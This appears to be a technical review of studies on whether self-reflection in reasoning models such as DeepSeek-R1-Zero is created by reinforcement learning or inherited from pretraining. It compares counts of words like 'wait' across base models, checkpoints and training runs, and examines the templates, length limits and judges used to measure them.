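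Researchers usually prompt a base model with worked examples, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better without them, averaging 38.2 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks when given only the question and 23.8 per cent when also given four examples. Alibaba reports using question-and-answer pairs from a chat model in pretraining Qwen2.5-Math. Liu and colleagues suspect that the company joined the questions and answers into continuous text, which would make these models resemble ones that have had supervised fine-tuning. Their self-reflection would still predate reinforcement learning, but they might have learned it from the chat model's answers rather than from ordinary web pages.

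DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest answering rate of the six models, so Liu and colleagues called it "a nearly pure base model". They inferred this from how it responds to a bare question, and its pretraining data could still contain reasoning traces. V3-Base matters more to the dispute than any Qwen model because R1-Zero was trained from it. Earlier studies had not tested it, and its size makes it expensive to run. Liu and colleagues hosted it themselves and asked it 500 MATH questions in the R1 template.

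For this test they tightened the pilot study's method. They searched the answers for 15 expressions, including "recheck", "reconsider", "double-check" and "go over the steps", and this time excluded "try again" as well as "wait". They also had GPT-4o-mini sort each answer into one of four categories: irrelevant or incoherent text, an answer without reflection, an answer with reflection, or bare Python code. They used each method to filter out the other's mistakes, and counted a question as showing self-reflection if at least one of its eight answers did.

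Keyword search and GPT-4o-mini can both mistake ordinary problem-solving for self-reflection. For one problem, a model proposed to try successive values of k and "check again", which triggers the keyword search although the model is only describing a loop. In another, it had to find the largest number below 500 that is a multiple of both 3 and 4. It tried 496, found that it is not divisible by 3, and then tried 492, which is correct. GPT-4o-mini labelled this self-reflection, but the model was only testing candidates in order.

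Liu and colleagues found what they call "a decent amount" of self-reflection in DeepSeek-V3-Base using the combined method. They plot the counts for each model and temperature, and support them with quite different excerpts from three answers.

The first answer contains the word "Aha!". The problem asks for the smallest n for which a long sum, beginning 1/(sin 45° sin 46°) + 1/(sin 47° sin 48°), equals 1/sin n°. The model misreads the pattern and pairs 45° with 47°. It then writes a formula for sin 3a, exclaims "Aha!" and proposes to use it. A working solution uses the identity

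1/(sin k° sin (k+1)°) = (cot k° − cot (k+1)°)/sin 1°

after which almost all the terms cancel and n = 1. The model's exclamation greets a new idea, and nothing in the excerpt goes back over earlier work. It is a marker without self-reflection.

The second answer, about the first 15 rows of Pascal's triangle, looks much more like R1-Zero. The model begins a calculation, writes "*awkward silence* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again", and then actually restarts. It gives (n+1)!/(2!(n−1)!) as the number of entries in the first n rows. This formula is correct and simplifies to n(n+1)/2, which gives 120 for 15 rows. The stage direction suggests that the model was drawing on text that imitates speech, perhaps of the kind that Yeo and colleagues found in forums.

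In the third answer, to a word problem about two dog walkers, the model finds that its equation has no valid solution and proposes to look for an error and recheck the problem's conditions. This is self-reflection with a clear reason, although the model doesn't use the words "wait" or "aha".

None of the three excerpts contains any of the 15 expressions in the keyword list. Unless the omitted parts of the answers contain one, the combined method would have missed all three, so it probably undercounts reflection in the style that made R1-Zero famous. The second and third excerpts still show that DeepSeek-V3-Base could stop, question its own solution and start again before any RL, so R1-Zero's training did not create that behaviour.

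### How often, and under what prompt

The plotted counts are harder to convert into a rate per answer, because a question counts if even one of its eight answers is reflective. If 1 per cent of answers were reflective, about 39 of the 500 questions would count, or nearly 8 per cent. Counting by question can therefore make rare self-reflection look up to eight times as common as it is in single answers.

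Liu and colleagues ran R1-Zero on the same questions and found self-reflection more often than in V3-Base. This fits the view that reinforcement learning amplifies a behavior the base model already has, although they found that self-reflection did not reliably go with higher accuracy. Part of the increase may be due to length, since R1-Zero's correct answers were about eight times as long as V3-Base's, averaging 4,965 characters against 621. A rate per thousand tokens would separate the effect of length from a greater tendency to reflect. Papers often omit even the base model's rate. Kou and colleagues point out that a 2026 report of self-verification emerging under zero-RL in a trillion-parameter model does not give the base model's rate for the same marker.

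The prompt also affects any count of self-reflection. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 69.0 per cent of the problems with no template, 50.6 per cent with Qwen's own and none with R1-Zero's. A test using only the R1-Zero template would have missed the model's mathematical ability, and an unsuitable template could hide a habit of re-checking just as completely.

A template could also produce reflection that the model would otherwise rarely show. R1-Zero's template does not ask for any checking, but the version Liu and colleagues used ends with an opening "think" tag, so the model starts by writing someone's thoughts. A base model continues a text in the style of similar texts, and written-down thoughts contain more hesitation and changes of course than textbooks do. Liu and colleagues compared templates by how well the models answered, and counted V3-Base's reflections only under the R1 template.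 Running the same 500 questions in a plain question-and-answer format, with the same detection method, would show how much the template contributes.

If the prompt template accounts for much of V3-Base's self-reflection, it would be wrong to describe V3-Base as a model that habitually re-checks its work. But the argument that reinforcement learning did not create self-reflection in R1-Zero would hardly change. DeepSeek used essentially the same template for every training question, so any self-reflection it prompted was available to the algorithm from the start.

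## Where the word "wait" enters a model's training

DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking" before any reinforcement learning, so it must have picked up that way of writing in pretraining. Outsiders can't find out when, because DeepSeek has published neither the pretraining text nor the intermediate versions of the model. Kou and colleagues used releases from developers who have published both to track the word "wait" across training stages, and compared how often 120 finished models write it. Counting the word doesn't measure the behaviour itself, but it can be done the same way at every stage, so it can show when the word arrives.

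### One word in 120 models

Kou and colleagues had each model answer problems from MATH500, usually several times per problem, and counted every spelling of "wait" per 1,000 tokens. Before evaluating the released zero-RL models, they decided to say that RL had introduced the word if the rate rose from below 0.05 to 0.05 or above and the increase was too large to be explained by sampling error.

Eighteen zero-RL runs started from base models below that threshold. The nine base models came from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families and had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" stayed below 0.05 in 17 of the 18 runs.

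Two models trained from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B show that the word has little to do with accuracy. Training raised the score of Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, an open zero-RL model, from 10.8 to 91.4 per cent on MATH500, and its output contained "wait" 4 times in 2,379,766 tokens. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek fine-tuned from the same base on R1's answers, scored 89.5 per cent, and its output contained the word 3.25 times per 1,000 tokens, about 1,900 times as often. Kou and colleagues sampled the distilled model at a lower temperature, which can change such rates several-fold, but hardly by a factor of 1,900.

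The 10.8 per cent is a misleading starting point. The base model got that score with Open-Reasoner-Zero's own prompt template, but it scored 35.8 and 50.4 per cent with two others. Measured from 50.4 per cent, the gain from RL is 41 points instead of 81. Templates probably inflate some of the other gains too.

| Model | Training step | MATH500 accuracy, before and after (%) | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, before and after |
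|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | zero-RL on Qwen2.5-32B | 10.8 → 91.4 | 0 → under 0.01 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B | zero-RL on Qwen3-4B-Base | 71.2 → 79.0 | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | fine-tuning on R1's answers | 35.8 → 89.5 | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
| OLMo-3 7B | mid-training | 0.1 → 35.7 | 0.04 → 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B RL-Zero | zero-RL on the OLMo-3 base | 52.3 → 84.9 | 5.07 → 12.68 |
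| MiMo-7B RL-Zero | zero-RL on the MiMo base | 65.8 → 76.4 | 4.95 → 6.62 |

Kou and colleagues added one part of the counting rule later, after some released models scored far below their developers' published results. They decided to count a released run only if they could reproduce at least half of its published accuracy and fewer than 20 per cent of its answers hit the length limit. This requirement didn't remove inconvenient cases, since without it the word stays absent in 22 of 23 runs.

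Other expressions of doubt did not replace "wait" either. Kou and colleagues searched for sentences that opened with a reconsidering expression, such as "however", "hmm", "hold on" or "let me check". In their own three zero-RL runs on Qwen2.5-Math, "however" accounted for at least 99.6 per cent of the matches. The few uses of "wait" in other models mostly differ from what DeepSeek described. A model trained from Mistral-Small-24B produced seven matches in 1.5 million tokens, and the genuine ones were all "But wait!" after the final answer.

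The exception among the 18 runs is General-Reasoner's borderline Qwen3 model, in which RL made "wait" more than a hundred times as common. The uses after RL look like real self-corrections, such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here. Let's re-examine." The base model alone doesn't explain the increase, because when Kou and colleagues ran their own RL on Qwen3-4B-Base, the rate only rose from 0.02 to 0.03, after briefly reaching 0.08 early in the run. General-Reasoner's training recipe alone doesn't explain it either, since the rate was only 0.04 after the same recipe was used on the larger Qwen3-14B-Base. The increase may require a particular combination of base model and recipe, or the difference may be due to chance, as there was only one run of each kind.

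### The stage at which the word arrives

OLMo-3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, can be examined most closely because the institute released checkpoints from each stage before RL. At three points during the main stage of pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote "wait" only 0.03 or 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. The rate rose to 4.03 after mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on a selected mixture of texts, which here included reasoning traces, and 88.6 per cent of the occurrences opened a sentence. It reached 4.94 after a third stage, which completed the base model before any RL.

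Before the hundredfold jump, the main-stage checkpoints solved at most 0.4 per cent of the MATH500 problems, and a model that can't produce a solution has little reason to reconsider one. Mid-training may therefore have supplied the word and the ability to use it at the same time. Kou and colleagues had ten annotators with PhD-level training judge 27 occurrences from each side of the jump, and 2 of the earlier and 15 of the later ones were judged reflective. The later share, 56 per cent, fell short of the 75 per cent threshold that Kou and colleagues had set in advance for calling these uses reflective. Multiplying the rates by the two shares gives very roughly 0.003 reflective uses per 1,000 tokens before mid-training and 2.2 after it. The increase is still large, but the raw rate overstates how often the model reconsidered its work.

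Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces has much the same effect. Of 14 models fine-tuned this way from a starting model that lacked "wait", 13 wrote it at least 0.5 times per 1,000 tokens afterwards. The fourteenth, NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, was trained on answers from a later version of R1. It begins 98.3 of every 1,000 sentences with "but" and 28.1 with "perhaps", but writes "wait" only 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens. Fine-tuned models seem to pick up whichever hedging words are common in their training examples.

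These comparisons are observational. The models also differ in data, size and training recipe, and the OLMo-3 checkpoints identify a stage of training but not the documents responsible. One experiment by Kou and colleagues comes closer to isolating the cause. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which does not write "wait", on 512 correct solutions containing sentences that began with "Wait,". The model then wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens, compared with 0.03 times for a copy fine-tuned on the same solutions with the word deleted. A few hundred examples can therefore be enough to make a model write "wait", although each example has far more influence in fine-tuning than in pretraining.

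### Models distilled from R1

A model can easily learn to write "wait" by imitation, so we can't learn what RL did by studying a model trained on R1's answers. Researchers often study these distilled models, which are much smaller and cheaper to run than R1. *Understanding Aha Moments* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared four of them, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, to the ordinary instruction-following versions of Qwen and Llama models of the same sizes. It called the distilled models "aha" models and the others "no-aha" models.

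The models had to solve puzzles that involved either working out which characters always lie from what they say about each other, or combining given numbers into an equation with a given result. Yang and colleagues tallied the first word of each sentence and found that the distilled models favoured "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alright", while the others favoured words such as "Determine", "According" and "First". The distilled models also preferred "I" to "we", which Yang and colleagues took to suggest greater self-awareness.

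The distilled models learned these habits by supervised fine-tuning on answers from R1, which had learned from rewritten R1-Zero solutions. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company preferred thinking that "incorporates reflection and verification" when it prepared those solutions. The use of "I" was also DeepSeek's choice of style.

Yang and colleagues compared the distilled models with instruction-tuned models rather than their base models, because a base model might not have followed the questions. That was reasonable for a study of how finished reasoning models behave, but it means that even the baselines had been through other training. They also acknowledged that self-reflection can appear before any RL, citing the pilot study by Liu and colleagues. Their results describe R1's style after other models have imitated it, and that style could be the same whether or not RL created it.

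RL on a distilled model has a similar problem. The model already uses "wait" when the run begins, so the run can only show whether RL makes the word more or less common. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, often discussed as a product of RL, also started from a model that had some initial fine-tuning on unreleased data.

### What DeepSeek-V3-Base had read

An appendix to the longer edition of *DeepSeek-R1* describes V3-Base's pretraining data. DeepSeek used web pages and e-books and did not intentionally add synthetic data. However, some of the web pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", so V3-Base may have learned indirectly from OpenAI's models. The data also included a lot of mathematics and code, from which DeepSeek concludes that the model had been exposed to a significant volume of reasoning traces.

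The disclosure doesn't show that V3-Base was trained on many solutions containing "wait". DeepSeek reports no search for such passages, and "reasoning trace" may just mean a worked solution here. The OpenAI answers may not be the source either, because if they resemble the output of the instruction-tuned models that Yang and colleagues examined, they are tidy explanations with little self-correction. Forum threads, in which Yeo and colleagues found many re-checking phrases, seem a more likely origin for an interjection like "*awkward silence* Wait".

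In the appendix, DeepSeek writes that this exposure enables the base model to generate plausible candidate solutions, among which RL can then "identify and optimize high-quality outputs". This is close to the account in which RL amplifies existing behaviours by selecting them. It is in tension with the main text, where DeepSeek describes how R1-Zero "naturally developed" sophisticated reasoning behaviours. Both can be true if the candidates came from pretraining and RL determined how the model combined and used them. But the appendix makes it harder to argue that R1-Zero had to discover reflection by itself.

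Kou and colleagues' tables do not include DeepSeek-V3-Base or R1-Zero. They found that zero-RL rarely introduces "wait", but the base models they studied had at most 32 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for V3-Base, and were all trained with outcome rewards on English mathematics. Excerpts published by Liu and colleagues suggest that V3-Base, like OLMo-3, already writes the word, but nobody has published its rate per 1,000 tokens.

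### When reinforcement learning starts from a model that writes "wait"

If V3-Base wrote "wait" at a noticeable rate, the relevant comparison is RL runs from other base models that also do. The released OLMo-3 run raised the word's frequency from about 5 to 12.7 occurrences per 1,000 tokens, averaged over six rounds of sampling. The frequency peaked at 17.0 at step 1,900 before falling back. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it rose from 4.62 to 17.10. In Xiaomi's MiMo-7B, the increase was smaller, from 4.95 to 6.62.

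The standard form "Wait," also became less common, falling from 88.9 per cent of occurrences in the OLMo-3 base to 37.5 per cent by the end of RL. Sentences opening with the word shrank from an average of 11.8 words to 6.1, and chains such as "Wait, wait" rose from 118 to 213 per 1,000 occurrences. Kou and colleagues quote an early sentence, "Wait, is that correct?", and a late one, "Wait, 2 is 2/1." The late sentence only restates a correct value. R1-Zero's "Wait, wait. Wait." resembles this late stage, when the model repeats a familiar expression and no longer always uses it to question something.

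The increase depends heavily on the sampling settings. At temperature 0.6 instead of 1.0, the final OLMo-3 checkpoint wrote "wait" 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens, compared with 5.1 for the base, and 29.1 per cent of its answers hit the length limit. At that rate, about once every thirteen tokens, the model is clearly not re-checking its work each time it writes the word.

Whether RL makes a model say "wait" more often also depends on the training recipe. Kou and colleagues ran their own GRPO training from the same OLMo-3 base for 400 steps. Without a penalty for drifting from the reference model, the rate of "wait" fell to 0.81 times its starting value, whereas the released run had reached 1.58 times by the same step. With a penalty coefficient of 0.001, which DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, the rate barely changed. It was 0.97 times the base's rate over all answers and 1.13 times over those that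 finished within the limit, a result Kou and colleagues recorded as undetermined under their own criteria. DeepSeek's counts rose steeply only from about step 8,000, so a 400-step run has limited bearing on R1-Zero, but it does show that RL doesn't automatically strengthen an existing habit.

After 400 steps of GRPO, the "wait" that Kou and colleagues had planted in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with the 512 "Wait," solutions had disappeared, with 0 occurrences in 3,066,514 tokens, while accuracy rose from 41.0 to 77.6 per cent. They had predicted that RL would amplify the word. Almost half of the fine-tuned model's answers had hit the limit of 3,072 tokens and earned no reward, so RL might have removed "wait" only because it occurred in long answers. But the word vanished from the finished answers too, and it vanished again when they raised the limit to 8,192 tokens.

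This looks like selection. The planted "Wait," opened sentences in short, correct solutions, and the model probably learned it as a matter of style. If answers that used it more were no more often correct, or were slightly worse, the reward would not have preserved it. When the researchers planted the neutral word "Next," in the same way, it declined somewhat less but still fell to about 12 per cent of its initial rate. This result is a reason not to assume that RL generally favours "wait". Where the word does spread, something about that base model or recipe must lead to higher rewards for using it.

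### Planted errors and a misleading judge

Kou and colleagues also tested whether a model is more likely to write "wait" after a mistake. For each problem, they took the opening steps of a correct solution, made a copy with an arithmetic error, and had the model continue both. They recorded whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. The OLMo-3 base model wrote it after 47.1 per cent of the openings with an error and 19.9 per cent of the correct ones. After zero-RL, the figures were 73.7 and 25.4 per cent.

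Both rates went up, so a simple count can't tell whether the word became a better signal or the model just wrote it more readily. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate a person's ability to notice something from their readiness to report it, measures the two separately. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent about 1. Sensitivity is then

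d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

This gives about 0.77 for the base model (−0.07 + 0.85) and 1.29 for the trained model (0.63 + 0.66). The criterion, which is half the sum of the two z-values with its sign reversed, fell from 0.46 to 0.01. A lower criterion means that the model writes the word more readily whether or not there is an error.

Before any RL, "wait" already occurred more than twice as often after an error as after correct work. RL made the word a better signal of errors but also a more frequent false alarm, and the trained model wrote it after a quarter of the correct openings. Kou and colleagues had expected the word to become less connected with errors as it became more common, but it didn't. The test covers only arithmetic errors that someone else inserted. It also checks only whether the word appears, so it does not show whether the model went on to fix the mistake.

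Researchers often measure revision by having a language model label the sentences in an answer that change an earlier step. Kou and colleagues checked this method against their panel of annotators, who labelled 60 sentences from the OLMo-3 base and a late checkpoint of the zero-RL run without knowing which model each came from. In the panel's labels, the share of revising sentences rose from 1.3 per cent in the base model to 15.9 per cent in the checkpoint. With the main judge, a small Qwen2.5 model, the share fell from 26.0 to 12.9 per cent, because the judge labelled far too many of the base model's sentences as revisions. With a second judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the share rose from 1.5 to 12.9 per cent, close to the panel's result.

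With only 60 sentences, the panel's figure for the late checkpoint could lie between 4.4 and 36.0 per cent. The annotators also settled their labels by discussion, so their independent agreement can't be measured. The result still matters for studies of base models, because a judge that counts revisions where there are none makes a base model look more reflective than it is. That favours the view that RL only amplifies reflection already present. Liu and colleagues guarded against this by combining their judge with a keyword search. The panel's figures also suggest that RL on OLMo-3 may have increased actual revision as well as the use of "wait".

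### Corrupted reasoning in pretraining checkpoints

A model that seldom writes "wait" on its own might still be able to reconsider a step when prompted. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, by the company Essential AI, examines that ability in 40 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2, the predecessor of OLMo-3. The researchers gave each checkpoint questions from six sets covering mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge. They followed each question with a chain of reasoning that led to a wrong answer, added "Wait," and let the model continue. In one version, the chain was usually a correct solution into which a stronger model had introduced errors. In the other, it was the checkpoint's own failed attempt.

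The 40 checkpoints and six question sets make 240 combinations. The models recovered from the introduced errors in 231 of them and from their own errors in 154. These totals are less impressive than they look, because a combination counts as a success if the checkpoint gets a single question right, and two of the sets with introduced errors contain more than 8,000 questions each.

The sets built from the models' own errors are smaller, but they have another weakness. They consist of questions that every checkpoint of the same size had failed, and a model that fails once may succeed on a second attempt by chance. Suppose there are 100 such questions and the model has a 2 per cent chance of answering each correctly on a second attempt. It would have an 87 per cent chance of getting at least one right, even if it never noticed a mistake. Having the checkpoints answer again without seeing the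 failed attempt would have measured this effect.

The study also defines reflection very broadly. An answer that openly acknowledges a mistake counts as explicit reflection, which a classifier based on DeepSeek-V3 detects. Any other correct answer counts as "implicit" reflection, even if the model ignored the faulty reasoning and solved the question from scratch.

The explicit cases are better evidence. Human labels on three of the question sets confirmed 95 to 100 per cent of the classifier's detections, though the classifier missed 24 to 39 per cent of the cases. With introduced errors, checkpoints with more pretraining acknowledged mistakes more often and answered more questions correctly. With the models' own errors, open acknowledgement still rose with the amount of pretraining, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.88 across the six sets, but accuracy rose much less reliably, with correlations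 between 0.09 and 0.69.

To see how much the added "Wait," contributed, the researchers repeated one mathematics test with no cue at all and with the cue "Wait, I made a mistake". Even without a cue, later checkpoints recovered from introduced errors more often, though they generally did so without mentioning the error. The results with a plain "Wait," fitted a simple mixture:

accuracy("Wait,") = e × accuracy(told of a mistake) + (1 − e) × accuracy(no cue)

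The variable e is the share of answers in which the model openly acknowledged an error, and the last term counts only answers that were correct without one. If e were 0.5 and the two accuracies were 60 and 20 per cent, the model would score 40 per cent with "Wait,". So the word helped to the extent that it got the model to look for an error, and otherwise the model performed as if the word weren't there.

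OLMo-2 thus learned to respond to "Wait," well before it had any strong tendency to write it. Kou and colleagues measured 0.16 occurrences per 1,000 tokens in the finished 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 base, a small fraction of OLMo-3's rate. Supervised fine-tuning removed even that, and later RL did not bring it back. Kou and colleagues also inserted "Wait," after correct steps in solutions by Qwen2.5-32B, a base model that never writes it. According to their main judge, the model then revised the step 36 points more often than after "Next,". But that judge agreed poorly with human readers on this task, so the size of the effect is unknown.

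### Why reports on Qwen2.5 seem to disagree

Liu and colleagues found more self-reflection in Qwen2.5's base models than in the other families they tested, but Kou and colleagues found almost no "wait" in them. The results differ mainly because the two studies looked for different words. Liu and colleagues left out "wait", which is the only word in Kou and colleagues' main count. Kou and colleagues also used a longer list of openers, but it overlaps little with the phrases that Liu and colleagues found, such as "recheck". Yeo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote "recheck" before RL and did not noticeably take up "wait" during it, which agrees with both studies.

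The studies also use different units. In their test of DeepSeek-V3-Base, Liu and colleagues counted a question if any of eight answers showed reflection, while Kou and colleagues counted words per 1,000 tokens. Suppose a base model's answers average 500 tokens and it writes some marker 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens, the threshold below which Kou and colleagues call a word absent. The marker would then appear in about 1 answer in 40, and in at least one of eight answers to about 18 per cent of the questions. At the same answer length, the 0.6 per cent that Zhu and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-1.5B would be only 0.012 markers per 1,000 tokens. A model can therefore count as reflective by Liu and colleagues' measure and still fall well below Kou and colleagues' threshold.

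Prompt templates and temperature probably don't explain why "wait" is so rare in the output of base models. Kou and colleagues sampled the Qwen2.5 base models at temperature 1.0, which makes rare words more likely than the lower temperatures that Liu and colleagues also used. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B with three templates, and it solved 16.9, 35.8 and 43.0 per cent of the problems, but "wait" stayed below 0.01 per 1,000 tokens with all three. Templates and temperature could still affect how often "recheck" and similar phrases appear, since Liu and colleagues saw more reflection at higher temperatures.

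Qwen2.5's base models sometimes re-checked their work in their own words, and zero-RL did not teach them to say "wait". Kou and colleagues' count can't show whether zero-RL taught them to re-check more often.

Qwen2.5 is also becoming unusual, because newer base models often write "wait" already, which makes them unsuitable for testing whether RL can introduce it. All four Qwen3.5 bases in Kou and colleagues' sample write it, from 0.93 times per 1,000 tokens in the 9-billion-parameter model to 1.96 in the smallest. Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B-Base, whose pretraining mixture includes reasoning data, reaches 4.18. Among answers that finished within the length limit, Alibaba's further training made the word rarer in the two smaller Qwen3.5 models and more common in the two larger ones.

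Early checkpoints from before reasoning traces entered the training data, like those of OLMo-3, would avoid the problem in principle, but they solved almost none of the MATH500 problems. GRPO has nothing to reinforce when every sampled answer is wrong. A clean test would need a base model that is good at mathematics but was trained on very little text in which people or models revise their conclusions.

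## Reflection counted during reinforcement learning runs

Counting reflective words or behaviours at intervals during a training run shows when a model's habits changed, while a before-and-after comparison shows only how much. DeepSeek made such counts for R1-Zero and based its revised definition of the "aha moment" on them.

### DeepSeek's word counts

DeepSeek asked three experts to suggest words that signal reflection and merged their suggestions into one list: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the count of these words rose gradually during R1-Zero's training to five to seven times its starting level. A separate plot of "wait" shows that the model hardly used the word early in training, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and used it far more after step 8,000. DeepSeek takes this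 to mean that the model learns different forms of reflection at particular stages.

Several of the ten words are common in ordinary mathematical writing. A solution may "evaluate" an integral or "check" a boundary case without going back over earlier steps, and "but" appears in any prose. The rise may also reflect longer answers, since DeepSeek describes a count and mentions no correction for length. If answers became about eight times longer, as in Liu and colleagues' comparison of V3-Base and R1-Zero, a five- to seven-fold rise per answer would leave the ten words at 63 to 88 per cent of their original rate per thousand tokens. This is a rough check because the two tests used different questions, but longer answers could account for the entire rise in the ten words' combined count.

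Longer answers alone could not explain the growth of "wait". A word that hardly occurs in short answers would still be rare in answers eight times as long, so R1-Zero must have become much more likely to write it at any given point.

DeepSeek does not report a starting rate for either curve. But a count that grows five- to seven-fold must start above zero, so the model already used the listed words when training began. DeepSeek describes "wait" as "nearly absent" early in training, which also allows for rare uses like the "Wait, I'm overthinking" that Liu and colleagues found in V3-Base. Both curves are consistent with training amplifying an existing behavior, though the increase in "wait" was much larger.

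The curves also come from a single run. Kou and colleagues note this limitation in the checkpoint series they studied, where repeated sampling measures variation between answers but not between runs. In a second run, R1-Zero might have started using "wait" at a different step, or hardly used it at all.

R1-Zero had evidently learned to solve most of the easier MATH problems well before it wrote "wait" often, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the late rise of "wait" marks the point at which the model learned to reason. On levels 1 to 3, its accuracy reached 90 to 95 per cent early in the run and stayed there. Accuracy rose from about 78 to 95 per cent on level 4 and from about 55 to 90 per cent on level 5.

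### The longer answer limit at step 8,200

Use of "wait" began to rise steeply within a few hundred steps of when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length. That change also made accuracy and average length jump.

A length limit affects which habits get rewarded. An answer that hits the limit usually stops before it states a result, so it earns no accuracy reward even if its reasoning was on track. Suppose that answers in which the model reconsiders its work are right 60 per cent of the time when they finish, and other answers are right 40 per cent of the time. If half of the reconsidering answers hit the limit, they succeed only 30 per cent of the time, and each round of selection multiplies the odds of reconsidering by 0.75. If a higher limit cuts the unfinished share to a tenth, they succeed 54 per cent of the time, and each round multiplies the odds by 1.35. Reconsidering would then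 become more common instead of less, even though the model had become no better at reasoning.

DeepSeek does not report how many answers hit the old limit. The average answer was much shorter than 32,768 tokens, so most answers must have finished, but the jump in average length suggests the limit was cutting off enough of them to matter.

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) varied the limit directly in *Ring-Zero*, which applied zero-RL to two base models of the Ling-2.5 family, with 104 billion and one trillion parameters. They trained the smaller model once with a limit of 16,000 tokens and once with 32,000. With the higher limit, the average answer was nearly twice as long, so much of the jump in length in DeepSeek's run could have come from the limit alone. The reward hardly improved, so the jump in accuracy is harder to explain this way.

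R1-Zero had been writing "wait" occasionally since step 4,000, before the limit was raised. The timing doesn't prove that the higher limit caused the later steep rise. DeepSeek dates the rise only to "after step 8000", and any increase before step 8,200 must have had another cause. Steady selection can also make a rare behavior suddenly more common without any change in the training. Restarting from the checkpoint at step 8,200 and training for the remaining 2,200 steps with the old limit would separate these explanations.

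### What the replications measured

The early replications mostly tracked accuracy and answer length. Liu and colleagues list three in which answers grew longer, as R1-Zero's had: SimpleRL-Zero, Open-Reasoner-Zero and TinyZero, which used an arithmetic game called Countdown. Answer length is a poor measure of how often a model writes "wait", a word that Open-Reasoner-Zero's 32-billion-parameter model almost never used.

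*VisualThinker* extended the claim to a model that also processes images. It applied RL on the SAT dataset directly to Qwen2-VL-2B, without supervised fine-tuning first. Accuracy on the vision benchmark CVBench reached 59.47 per cent, roughly 30 points above the base model and about 2 points above a version trained with supervised fine-tuning. The study presents self-reflection and longer answers as the first successful replication of R1-Zero's "aha moment" in such a model. However, the accuracy gain doesn't show that the reflection was new, because that depends on how often Qwen2-VL-2B reflected before training.

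Tang and colleagues make the most ambitious claim, that their trillion-parameter model spontaneously developed five behaviours, including self-verification and a human-like tone. They had needed a hand-designed reward to encourage self-verification in their 104-billion-parameter model. The larger model, which has 63 billion parameters active at a time, solved 89.1 per cent of AIME 2024 after 3,600 steps, compared with 71.7 per cent after 5,200 steps for the smaller one.

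The evidence for these behaviours is a set of excerpts. In one, the model writes "Wait, but I might have a brain fart here" and considers whether an algebraic result might change under certain conditions. In another, it checks that the probabilities in its solution sum to one. The excerpts show that the trained model re-checks its work, but without a rate for the base model they can't show that the habit was new. The training also doubled the answer limit every 800 steps, from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, so even full counts would have been open to the same doubt as DeepSeek's.

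Tang and colleagues lean towards amplification as the explanation. They suspect that the human-like phrases come from internet forums and other records of people thinking, and they write that zero-RL can't supply concepts or techniques missing from the pretraining data. In their account, the base model rarely reasons step by step because it gives the relevant tokens a low probability.

They chose their algorithm for this reason. It strengthens rare tokens more than GRPO does, because it lets every token contribute to the update even when its probability has already changed a lot. In a comparison on the 104-billion-parameter model, this algorithm and DAPO, another GRPO variant that favours rare tokens, raised reward and answer length faster than GRPO, but training with them was less stable. The algorithm therefore partly determines how suddenly a rare habit appears in a training curve.

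### Ten base models under one recipe

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, measured behaviour from the beginning of training. They ran GRPO on ten base models, training each on about 8,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH, with difficulty matched to the model. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no reward for format.

GPT-4o labelled four behaviours in the models' answers to OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, at intervals during training. Verification (checking an intermediate result) and backtracking (abandoning an approach after finding an error) are kinds of self-reflection. Enumeration (working through cases) and subgoal setting (breaking a problem into smaller steps) are ordinary problem-solving. Zeng and colleagues describe the trends for eight of the models. The accuracy figures are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

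| Base model | Accuracy, before and after (%) | Labelled behaviour during training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 12.1 → 20.9 | subgoal setting up four- to five-fold, verification also up |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.5 → 36.1 | the same |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3 → 55.2 | strong from the start, little change |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9 → 61.9 | strong from the start, little change |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 → 22.0 | verification and enumeration up three- to four-fold |
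| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3 → 29.2 | verification and enumeration up three- to four-fold |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6 → 49.6 | verification and backtracking from nearly 0 to about 50% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 5.3 → 18.6 | low throughout |

Every model became more accurate, but the change in its reflective behaviour depended on how common that behaviour was before training. The two larger Qwen models in the table gained about 15 points in accuracy while reflecting hardly more or less often than before. They would have been a poor choice for testing whether RL creates reflection, although most early replications used Qwen2.5. In Llama and DeepSeek-Math, GPT-4o could already detect a low level of verification before training, so RL amplified an existing behaviour.

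Mistral-Small-24B is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can create reflection, which Zeng and colleagues say emerged "from scratch" in this model. In their example, the trained model substitutes its solution back into the original expression, finds that it fails a condition, writes "let's try another possibility" and reaches the correct answer. DeepSeek's "aha" transcript doesn't show the model correcting itself.

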